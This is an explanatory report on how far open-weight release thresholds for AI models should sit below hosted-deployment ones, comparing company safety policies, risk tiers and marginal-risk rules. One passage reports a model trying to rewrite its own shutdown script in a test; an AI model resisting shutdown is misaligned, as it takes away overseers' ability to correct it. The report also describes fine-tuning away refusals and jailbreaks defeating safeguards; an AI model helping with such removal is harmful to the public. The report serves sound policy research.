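# How far below hosted-deployment thresholds should open-release thresholds for AI models sit?

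## What does it mean for an open-release threshold to sit below a hosted one?

A company can release an AI model it has trained to the public in two main ways. In hosted deployment, the company runs the model on its own computers, and people send it requests through a website, or their software does so through an API. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the weights and run or modify the model on their own machines. Many AI companies have written safety policies that limit how dangerous a model may be at release. Some developers and policy researchers think the limit should be lower for publishing weights than for hosting, but they disagree considerably about how much lower, and even about what units to use to measure the difference.

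Hosting and publication are two points on a scale of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels, running from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). Downloadable weights come next, and at the far end the developer also releases the training data and code. Open-weight is therefore a weaker condition than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many releases that developers call "open" leave out the data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still change it, which matters most for questions of risk.

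### Thresholds and tiers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires new safeguards or forbids release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it when it can give meaningful help to a novice with only a basic technical background in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy still allows the company to host such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

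Some policies sort models into tiers ordered by risk. Microsoft uses four: low, medium, high and critical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A policy's hosted ceiling is the highest level of danger at which it still allows hosted deployment with safeguards. Its open-release threshold is the level of danger at or above which it forbids publishing the weights.

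### What a host can control

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's computers, and most of the host's controls depend on this. The host can use separate programs to screen prompts and answers for signs of misuse. It can keep logs and watch for suspicious patterns. It can check who its customers are, limit how many requests each one sends, and close the accounts of those who break the rules. If a fault turns up, it can fix the model for all users at once or take it offline.

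Publishing the weights ends nearly all of this. Once people run the model on their own hardware, the developer can no longer monitor use, check customers, limit request rates or ban accounts. The developer can still publish filters along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this well worth doing but note that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch the filters off. The remaining benefits are modest. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), published filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and companies can build them into their own products.

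Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will refuse them too until someone trains the refusals out. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even methods designed to resist this. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do it, but only one person has to for others to get the altered model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

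Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns the material and a few minutes of fine-tuning will not restore it. A licence that forbids harmful uses also still applies after release, but users can ignore it. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

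Developers can also withdraw a hosted model more completely than an open one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have replaced the file on its download page but not the copies people already had. Removing a download slows the spread, and Bengio and colleagues think it puts a significant barrier in the way of casual misusers, but a determined misuser will find a copy elsewhere.

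### The reason for a margin

The basic case for a stricter limit on publication follows from this list. A host's safeguards reduce the risk from a model's abilities, so a host can offer a fairly dangerous model and still keep the remaining risk tolerable. Publication permanently removes most of those safeguards, which makes the same model riskier as a download than as a service. To hold both to the same risk limit, a policy has to stop publication at a lower level of ability.

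A recent test gives a rough sense of how much risk a host's guardrails can remove. Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The result doesn't give a general ratio, because it covers one behaviour in one evaluation and concerns the model's own conduct, while most thresholds concern people who misuse a model. But the guardrails did cut the rate by more than two thirds, and a person running downloaded weights doesn't have to use any.

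The argument for a lower open-release threshold depends on how well hosting prevents misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's guardrails too. The weaker the hosted safeguards are, the less risk publication adds, and the smaller the margin between the two thresholds should be. This could be a reason to publish more freely or, equally, a sign that the hosted threshold is too high.

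A very wide margin also has drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, but that keeping other models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. If wide margins had no drawbacks, a policy could simply forbid open weights, and nobody would need to work out how wide the margin should be.

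### The margin and its units

The margin is the distance between the hosted ceiling and the open-release threshold. If a policy allows hosting up to level H and forbids publication at level O and above, the margin is H − O. If the policy uses tiers, the simplest measure is the number of tiers in which a developer may host a model but not publish it. For example, a policy that lets developers host low-, medium- and high-risk models but publish only low- and medium-risk ones has a margin of one tier.

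Proposals use at least five kinds of unit. The rules in this table are invented examples, there to show the form.

| Unit | What a rule could look like | What one must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Host up to "high", publish up to "medium" | Which tier the model falls in |
| Distance from a reference model | Publish only what is weaker than the best open-weight model | How both models do on the same tests |
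| Months | Publish six months after closed models reach the same level | When they reached it |
| Capability score or training compute | Publish below four fifths of the score, or a tenth of the compute, at which hosting stops | A trusted score, or a count of the operations used in training |
| Expected harm | Publish if expected yearly harm stays under the limit for hosting | Numbers of attacks, success rates, damage |

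Tiers are easy to state but hard to compare. Microsoft's medium tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives an existing expert some assistance with a known threat. Its high tier covers, among other things, a model that gives a person of medium skill, such as a science graduate, meaningful help with a known threat. Moving from medium to high changes who can do the damage, but no one has said how much risk that adds. One tier in another company's policy may represent a much larger or smaller increase in risk.

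A threshold set relative to a reference model moves when the reference changes, unlike one set on a fixed scale. For example, DeepSeek's new policy places a model in one of three levels depending on whether it matches the strongest open-weight model or the closed frontier (the most capable models whose weights are not public).

A gap measured in months also depends on the closed frontier. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it, and it varies with the skill and the date. Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year on prominent benchmarks. For cyber abilities, the UK AI Security Institute later estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported. These figures describe past lags, whereas a rule in months would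 set a minimum. How much a six-month delay reduces the danger depends on how much closed models improve in that time and how defenders use it.

Capability scores and training compute are indirect measures of danger, although they look more exact. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from 39 benchmarks on a single scale of general ability, which is a proxy for danger. Training compute is in turn a proxy for general ability.

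Expected harm comes closest to what people actually care about. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks in a year by their chance of success and by the damage each success does, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and add up the results for all the kinds of attack they consider. They then multiply by an exposure scalar, a number for how much harm one form of access allows relative to a public API:

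harm under release form r = s<sub>r</sub> × harm through a public API

The scalar is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights. If it were 2 for open weights, publishing a model would do twice the harm of hosting it. A policy with the same harm limit for both channels could then allow publication only of models whose harm when hosted would be at most half the limit. The formula is a simplification, and Anterola and colleagues call their values for the scalars illustrative.

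None of these units converts neatly into another. For instance, converting a margin of one tier into months requires knowing how fast models move up the tiers, and that speed changes.

The word "margin" can also refer to two reasons for caution that are easy to confuse. The first is that open release loses some safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the safeguards that still work, so a policy that sets the same residual risk limit for hosted and open release already implies a lower capability threshold for open release. The second is that the risk estimate may be wrong. Tse and colleagues argue that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, because no one knows how well the built-in safeguards will hold, and a mistaken release is permanent. A policy may therefore also want to require open models to come in well under the limit. A scheme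 that adds this cushion but tests the model with its hosted filters on misses the larger problem, which is the loss of safeguards.

### A direction without a number

Most policies and proposals say the open-release threshold should be lower, but few say by how much. Tse and colleagues write that thresholds for open-weight models "may need to sit lower" than for proprietary ones, and that developers should set the triggers in their tests "more conservatively". They give no figure for either and note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, also without numbers, and found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights.

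DeepSeek gave more detail in a policy summary of 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes separate assessments for hosting and for publication, with every candidate for publication tested without the service's guardrails. For the most capable models, the policy requires a sufficient buffer between residual risk and the red line, the level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, but it too does not say how large that buffer must be. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the following day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so it is unclear whether the policy is in force.

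Suppose a developer's model, Larch, falls in the "high" tier for biology under a four-tier policy because it can give a novice real help towards a known biological weapon. The policy allows hosting at that tier with filters, monitoring and customer checks, and the developer has hosted Larch on those terms without serious trouble. Larch is more capable than any model whose weights are public, but the best closed models passed its level six months ago and have improved since. Training Larch took about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It refuses dangerous requests, but what it could do without the refusals is unknown because nobody has yet tried malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

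The developer now wants to publish the weights. A policy that says only "lower" does not tell its safety team whether it may.

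## How do risk-tier schemes lower the ceiling for open weights?

Larch's developer already has a policy with tiers, so the easiest way to define "lower" is to move down one tier. The developer rates a model by what it could do without safeguards. It may still host a model in a dangerous tier if the safeguards are strong enough, but a model that needs those safeguards to meet the risk limit would exceed that limit if released for download. Models that meet the limit without special safeguards fall in the tier below, so the top of that tier is the ceiling for open release.

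The rule follows from several of the policies discussed here, though none states it in those words, given the premise that, with current technology, users can train a model's refusals out of it. The argument for dropping a tier would weaken if a developer found a safeguard that still worked after the weights were published.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The most detailed scheme written specifically for open weights is the joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. Tse and colleagues start from three zones in the more general *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026, and work out what each zone means for a model that anyone can download.

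| Zone | General framework | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for effects |
| Yellow | Deploy with enhanced safeguards and authorisation | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted researchers or an API |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release until a re-evaluation |

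The main difference is in the yellow zone. Under the general framework, developers manage yellow-zone risk by checking who their users are, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. These measures all depend on the developer controlling the connection between the user and the model. Developers can therefore host models up to the top of yellow, but can publish them immediately and without restriction only up to the top of green, one zone lower.

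An open-weight model qualifies as green only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the published model and for versions other people might make from it, including ones fine-tuned for harm.

Yellow doesn't permanently rule out publication, though. One option is a staged release, which can end with the weights public, as it did for Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. It isn't obvious what has to change before the weights are published. The model's abilities stay the same throughout, so its risk as a download falls only if society's defences have improved. Otherwise, the developer must have learned that the risk was smaller than it feared.

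### Four dimensions and no number

Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to judge how much lower the thresholds for open weights should be.

The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and what rules and oversight apply there. A host can keep this fairly uniform, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a personal project, under any country's laws.

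Threat source covers who or what could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. A host can try to block some of these users, but publishing the weights gives all four groups access.

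Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning that an attack would fail without them. A developer can assess a hosted model as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring on. For open weights, the developer has to estimate the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model through fine-tuning.

The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Resilience rises, for instance, when companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders. Open weights can also add to resilience, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems.

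A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what resilience can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together, without a separate test for each or a formula for combining them, so two careful teams could consider all four and still set quite different thresholds.

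Resilience is particularly awkward to apply, because a developer can't release weights only to well-defended countries. Özcan and colleagues argue that countries need to align their risk assessments because people can download and run an open-weight model anywhere.

The gap in model abilities is somewhat wider than one zone. Tse and colleagues want the zone boundaries themselves to be lower for open weights, so the open-release threshold falls below the point at which a hosted model would enter the yellow zone. They don't specify how far below.

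### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no separate threshold for publishing weights, but a similar gap follows from its two thresholds, High and Critical, which it applies in three fields. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

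| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic technical training make a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
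| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI can deploy a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For malicious users, OpenAI lists three claims a developer might try to establish: the model reliably refuses to help, monitoring catches users who get past the refusals before they do too much damage, or the people with access can be trusted. With current methods, none of these claims holds once the weights are public, so open release has to stop below High.

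Security requirements are a second reason to set a lower ceiling for open weights. OpenAI requires strong security controls for High models in all three fields. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commit to such controls for their more dangerous models to stop people from stealing the weights. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose. This argument matters most for AI self-improvement, where reaching High triggers security controls but no safeguards against misuse. Without it, the framework would imply no margin between the hosted and open thresholds at High in that field.

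Neither argument amounts to a ban. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a fresh assessment, and it expects its testers to fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to publish, as it did with gpt-oss. A High model could pass in principle if its safeguards held up. The decision also rests on judgement, because an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the framework sets no figure for how far risk must fall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests either, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell exactly where High begins.

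### When the hosted ceiling moves

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its framework called for halting further development of any such model until it had. The highest tier it could host was therefore High. That began to change in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards.

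This exposes an ambiguity in the phrase "one tier lower". If it means one tier below the highest tier that a company hosts, OpenAI could start publishing High models as soon as it hosts a Critical one. That seems clearly wrong, because OpenAI's better safeguards for Astra don't protect anyone from a High model running on somebody else's computer.

The rule makes more sense if it refers to the lowest tier that needs safeguards. On that reading, open release still stops below High. Once OpenAI hosts Astra, the margin between open release and hosted deployment grows from one tier to more than one, though the limit on open weights hasn't changed. OpenAI may also redraw the tiers, since it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect more capable models.

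### Meta's single rule for every kind of release

Meta applies the same standards to open releases, controlled API access and closed deployments, but the way it tests its safeguards still creates a margin between open and hosted thresholds.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, has three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model rated high could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping people with little training make a biological weapon. Meta will deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. For a closed deployment, Meta considers attackers who can send the model any prompt. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. If the safeguards withstand prompting but not further training, Meta could host the model but could not release its weights.

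How a model is released can affect its risk rating as well as its safeguards. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, its testers first train the model in the relevant dangerous skills to find the most it can do. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk for an ordinary API and high risk for open release.

In Meta's example of a passing score for biology safeguards, a model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks to get round its refusals. Meta says that it may demand more where the form of deployment adds risk, but it doesn't give a separate figure for open weights. A hosted model could give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions under attack and still meet this part of the standard, though account monitoring might catch some of the attackers.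 If hosted safeguards let that much through, publishing the weights removes less protection than one might think, and it is harder to justify setting the ceiling for open weights a full tier lower.

A wider margin between the hosting and open-release thresholds doesn't have to mean a stricter rule for open weights. The 2025 version of Meta's policy attached the instruction "Do not release" to the high risk level, and the 2026 version replaced it with "Deploy with mitigations". If the old instruction covered hosting as well as publication, Meta had no margin at that level until it relaxed its rule for hosting.

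### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues also call their proposal tiered, but their tiers are forms of access, with no capability levels attached. They describe four outcomes:

- Most models can remain openly available.
- If a frontier model exceeds a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits, credentialed researchers can apply to download it. The precedent is biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive data with approved researchers.
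- Other researchers can work with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no direct access to the weights.
- If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model at all.

Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to determine the thresholds. They set no ceiling for hosted models, so one can't calculate a margin from their proposal. The proposal adds a set of options between hosting a model and publishing it to everyone. A strict one-tier rule ignores these options, which could preserve some of the research benefits of open weights. The main weakness of vetted downloads is that a single leak turns them into an open release. Özcan and colleagues accept that such programmes need security standards for recipients and continuing money and staff.

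### Larch and two models at a boundary

Larch can give a novice real help towards making a known biological weapon, so it rates High on OpenAI's scale. The developer could host it with adequate safeguards but could not publish its weights. In the Concordia AI and Z.AI scheme, Larch would probably be yellow. The developer could keep hosting it, give vetted researchers more access and consider publishing the weights later. Under Meta's policy, the developer could not complete the open-release assessment, because nobody has tried to bring out Larch's most dangerous abilities through further training. Özcan and colleagues might allow credentialed researchers to download it if the scientific case were good enough.

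So all four hold back unrestricted weights for now. Larch's tier does not depend on how much computing power was used to train it, or on the best closed models having passed its level six months ago.

The answer is much less stable for models close to a boundary, as Meta's cybersecurity tests show. They begin with simple hacking puzzles, and a model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta gives it harder tests. There it could earn a high rating by, for example, completing a realistic attack on a company-sized network within ten attempts and without setting off an alarm.

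The test can put two models with identical abilities in different tiers by chance. Suppose each can complete only one of the network attacks, with a 5% chance of success per attempt. Over ten attempts, each model has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once. The chance that one succeeds and the other fails is then about 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and in that case the developer could publish one model but not the other.

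Any cut-off has this problem, including one for hosting, but a host can correct a wrong rating afterwards. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only response Tse and colleagues can point to is one from the wider ecosystem.

### How wide is a tier?

A more basic problem is that companies designed their tiers for other purposes. OpenAI's thresholds determine when it needs safeguards and security controls. Nobody chose the gap between High and Critical to match the protection a model loses when its weights are published, so there is no particular reason to expect that it does.

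Suppose, for illustration, that models are scored by the harm they would do without safeguards, and that hosting prevents two thirds of that harm. Suppose also that High, the top tier a developer may host, runs from 10 to 30. A hosted model at the top of High then does 30 × 1/3 = 10 units of harm. A published model just below High also does about 10, so the one-tier rule holds hosted and published models to the same limit.

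Dropping one tier gives a good answer in the earlier example only because of the tier's width, which nobody has measured. If High runs only from 10 to 12, the worst hosted model does 4 units of harm while the worst published model does nearly 10, so the rule is far too lax towards open weights. If High runs from 10 to 100, the worst hosted model does about 33 units, and the rule is too strict. The developer could publish models more than three times as dangerous as the rule permits without exceeding the risk it already accepts from hosting.

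Real tiers appear to vary about as much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that one way for a model to reach Microsoft's high tier for weapons is to give an expert meaningful help in developing a novel threat, and that one way to reach the critical tier is to give the same help with a "highly dangerous" novel threat. A model that can do the first may be very close to doing the second. If Microsoft hosted models up to the top of the high tier and released weights only for models below that tier, the margin between the hosting and release thresholds might be almost nothing on this route.

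OpenAI's High tier in biology looks much wider. It starts when a model can help a novice make a known threat and ends when a model can help an expert create a dangerous new one, or make one without human involvement. Many generations of models might fall within it, or very few if progress is fast.

Risk tiers also differ between companies. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model in 2025 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the same period, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. Either way, a margin in one company's policy doesn't restrain another company.

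### The case for coarse tiers

A defender of tiers can reply that their coarseness makes compliance easier to check. An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a model that it rated High, but it is much harder to check whether the company has kept the "sufficient buffer" that DeepSeek's policy summary called for. The EU code's demand for measurable tiers supports this argument.

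Coarse tiers also suit the quality of the evidence. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Estimates for open weights are even less certain. A margin of, say, 17% of a benchmark score would imply more precision than the tests have.

This argument seems right, but it supports simple tiers in general more than it supports the particular tiers companies use now. An auditor can verify that a company followed the rule for a High model, but the company usually assigns the rating itself. At Meta, two senior employees do this. A company that wants to publish has a motive to find that its model falls just below the boundary.

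Once a model reaches 75% on the simple hacking puzzles, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until the harder tests are complete. Developers could partly remedy the problem by applying the same principle to every decision about open weights, putting a model in the higher tier whenever their tests can't rule that tier out. Rowan and Maple would then both stay unpublished. This would also leave a margin for error without anyone having to settle on a number.

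Fixed tiers also limit how much risk can build up over successive releases. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. The disadvantage is that a fixed ceiling doesn't adjust as the tools available elsewhere change. OpenAI defines High in biology by comparison with the tools people had in 2021, so a model can count as High even if another developer has already published weights that are just as dangerous. Holding the model back may then prevent very little harm.

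OpenAI may relax its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition would be difficult to meet for a model whose weights OpenAI wanted to publish if the other developer had offered its model only through an API.

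## How do rules tied to already available models set the ceiling?

A fixed tier can hold back a model even when an equivalent one is already public. Some developers therefore compare each candidate with an existing reference model and ask how much risk releasing the candidate would add, which is called its marginal risk.

### DeepSeek's three levels

Under its policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download, and with a frontier reference set of the leading models that companies offer only through an API or another controlled channel. It compares them separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It does not use overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is because a model can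 trail the frontier on average and still lead it in one dangerous skill.

| Level | Position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
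| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis that finds a documented margin between residual risk and the red line, and the committee's approval |

The test without hosted filters applies at every level. An L1 model escapes the red-line analysis and needs no approval from the committee.

智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that at L2, DeepSeek must apply its mitigations strictly and prioritise those that still work after release. That favours mitigations made during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data. The measures DeepSeek lists for the release itself (documentation, licence terms and monitoring public reports of misuse) are weaker.

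At L3, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a margin below the red line. This rule applies if a model reaches L3 in even one risk area, so it covers a model at L1 for biology and L3 for hacking.

Hosting and publication need separate approvals. For each, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Hosted filters count as safeguards for the API but not for the download. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

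DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to 刘, they come from management, safety, legal, policy, models, product and operations, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that release them. These precautions are reasonable, but all the voting members work for DeepSeek, which wants to publish its models.

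The policy puts no number on the L3 margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. 智东西 lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. The model card that accompanies each release must give the risk areas DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. An outsider could therefore check that DeepSeek gave a reason, but not how large the margin was.

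The gap between hosting and publishing varies by level. At L1, there is hardly any gap because DeepSeek can do both. At L2, it can do both if the model passes the extra checks. L3 is the only level where a published model must do better than "acceptable", and the size of the gap there is unknown.

In general ability, Larch is ahead of every open-weight model and behind the best closed ones. If the same is true in biology, it would be an L2 model, and its developer would need the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. The test without guardrails might mislead them, though, because ChinaTechNews describes it as removing external filters, and Larch would still refuse dangerous requests without those filters. To learn what Larch could do for someone who had trained out its refusals, the developer would have to train them out too.

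### The decision to publish Inkling

Before Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, it asked whether publication would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. The company could ask this fairly narrow question, which *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out, because neither model was among the most capable at the frontier.

The company first ran its own tests. For weapons and hacking, testers checked what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Other tests covered direct requests for harmful content, misbehaviour when the models used software tools, and harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

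Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found an ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open-weight models allow. In some areas, they found instead that Inkling's safeguards were no weaker than its competitors'. This finding is weak evidence about misuse of a downloaded model, because people can train out its refusals.

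In the last and most relevant test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking evaluations. The fine-tuned models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publication was "not likely to add material risk".

It also wrote that a finding of no advance in dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its reference can still give more people the same ability, so the company also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise, easier to obtain, or more useful because it handles images and sound.

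Figures collected in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) suggest that this is a serious concern. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. Very few people can run such a model at home, so a small model with the same dangerous abilities would expand access to them much more than a capability comparison implies. Running costs also vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per run, not per successful attack, so they don't rank the models by danger, but they do show that models with similar test scores can differ a lot in who can afford to use them at scale.

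Thinking Machines never says how much added risk would be "material". This mattered less for Inkling because people could already download models that were comparable or stronger in the same dangerous fields. The company expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards open weights.

### Distance from the closed frontier

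Concordia AI and Z.AI use the comparison for another purpose. In their framework, a model's position relative to the closed frontier determines how hard the developer should look at it, while the green, yellow and red zones determine whether it may publish. Tse and colleagues distinguish three positions:

- For a model beyond the closed frontier, they ask for the most intensive testing before release, an audit by a third party, and continuous monitoring afterwards.
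- For a model level with the frontier, they ask for standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- For a model well below the frontier, simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community will do.

This seems a sensible way to spend limited testing effort, but it has two weaknesses. The framework gives no cut-off for "well below" the frontier, so it is unclear whether a model like Larch, which is six months behind, qualifies. Continuous monitoring is also hardly possible once people have downloaded the weights.

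Tse and colleagues doubt that a comparison at the time of release is enough. They cite DeepSeek's R1, where better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past the model's refusals, and later fine-tuning could weaken its protections further. They recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release changes materially. They add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

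### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model?

All these rules are based on the idea that withholding a model achieves little if people can get an adequate substitute. Commey's paper tests this idea with a mathematical model of a laboratory that has built a dangerous but useful AI system and must decide how to release it. The result depends on which of three groups of people are affected by delaying release.

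Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for other routes to the same ability. They might steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. The many organisations and software maintainers who defend systems often lack those routes. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and become more numerous as access gets easier.

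Suppose the developer withholds the model. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at some random time, with a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. Publishing the weights raises that probability to 1 at once. If the model is worth q to the group, publication therefore adds

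q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

to the ability one can expect the group to have at time t.

With the starting rates and a model equally useful to both sides, publication adds 0.39q to the adversaries and 0.50q to the defenders after one year. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding the model gives the adversaries a lead, and publication helps the defenders more. If defenders find substitutes faster (λ = 1.5, compared with 0.2 for adversaries), publication helps the adversaries more, adding 0.82q to them and 0.22q to the defenders.

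Publishing a model can help adversaries more than defenders even when adversaries would find a substitute sooner, because the model may be more useful for attack than for defence. In a case Commey gives, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is worth five times as much to adversaries, so publication helps them slightly more than it helps defenders.

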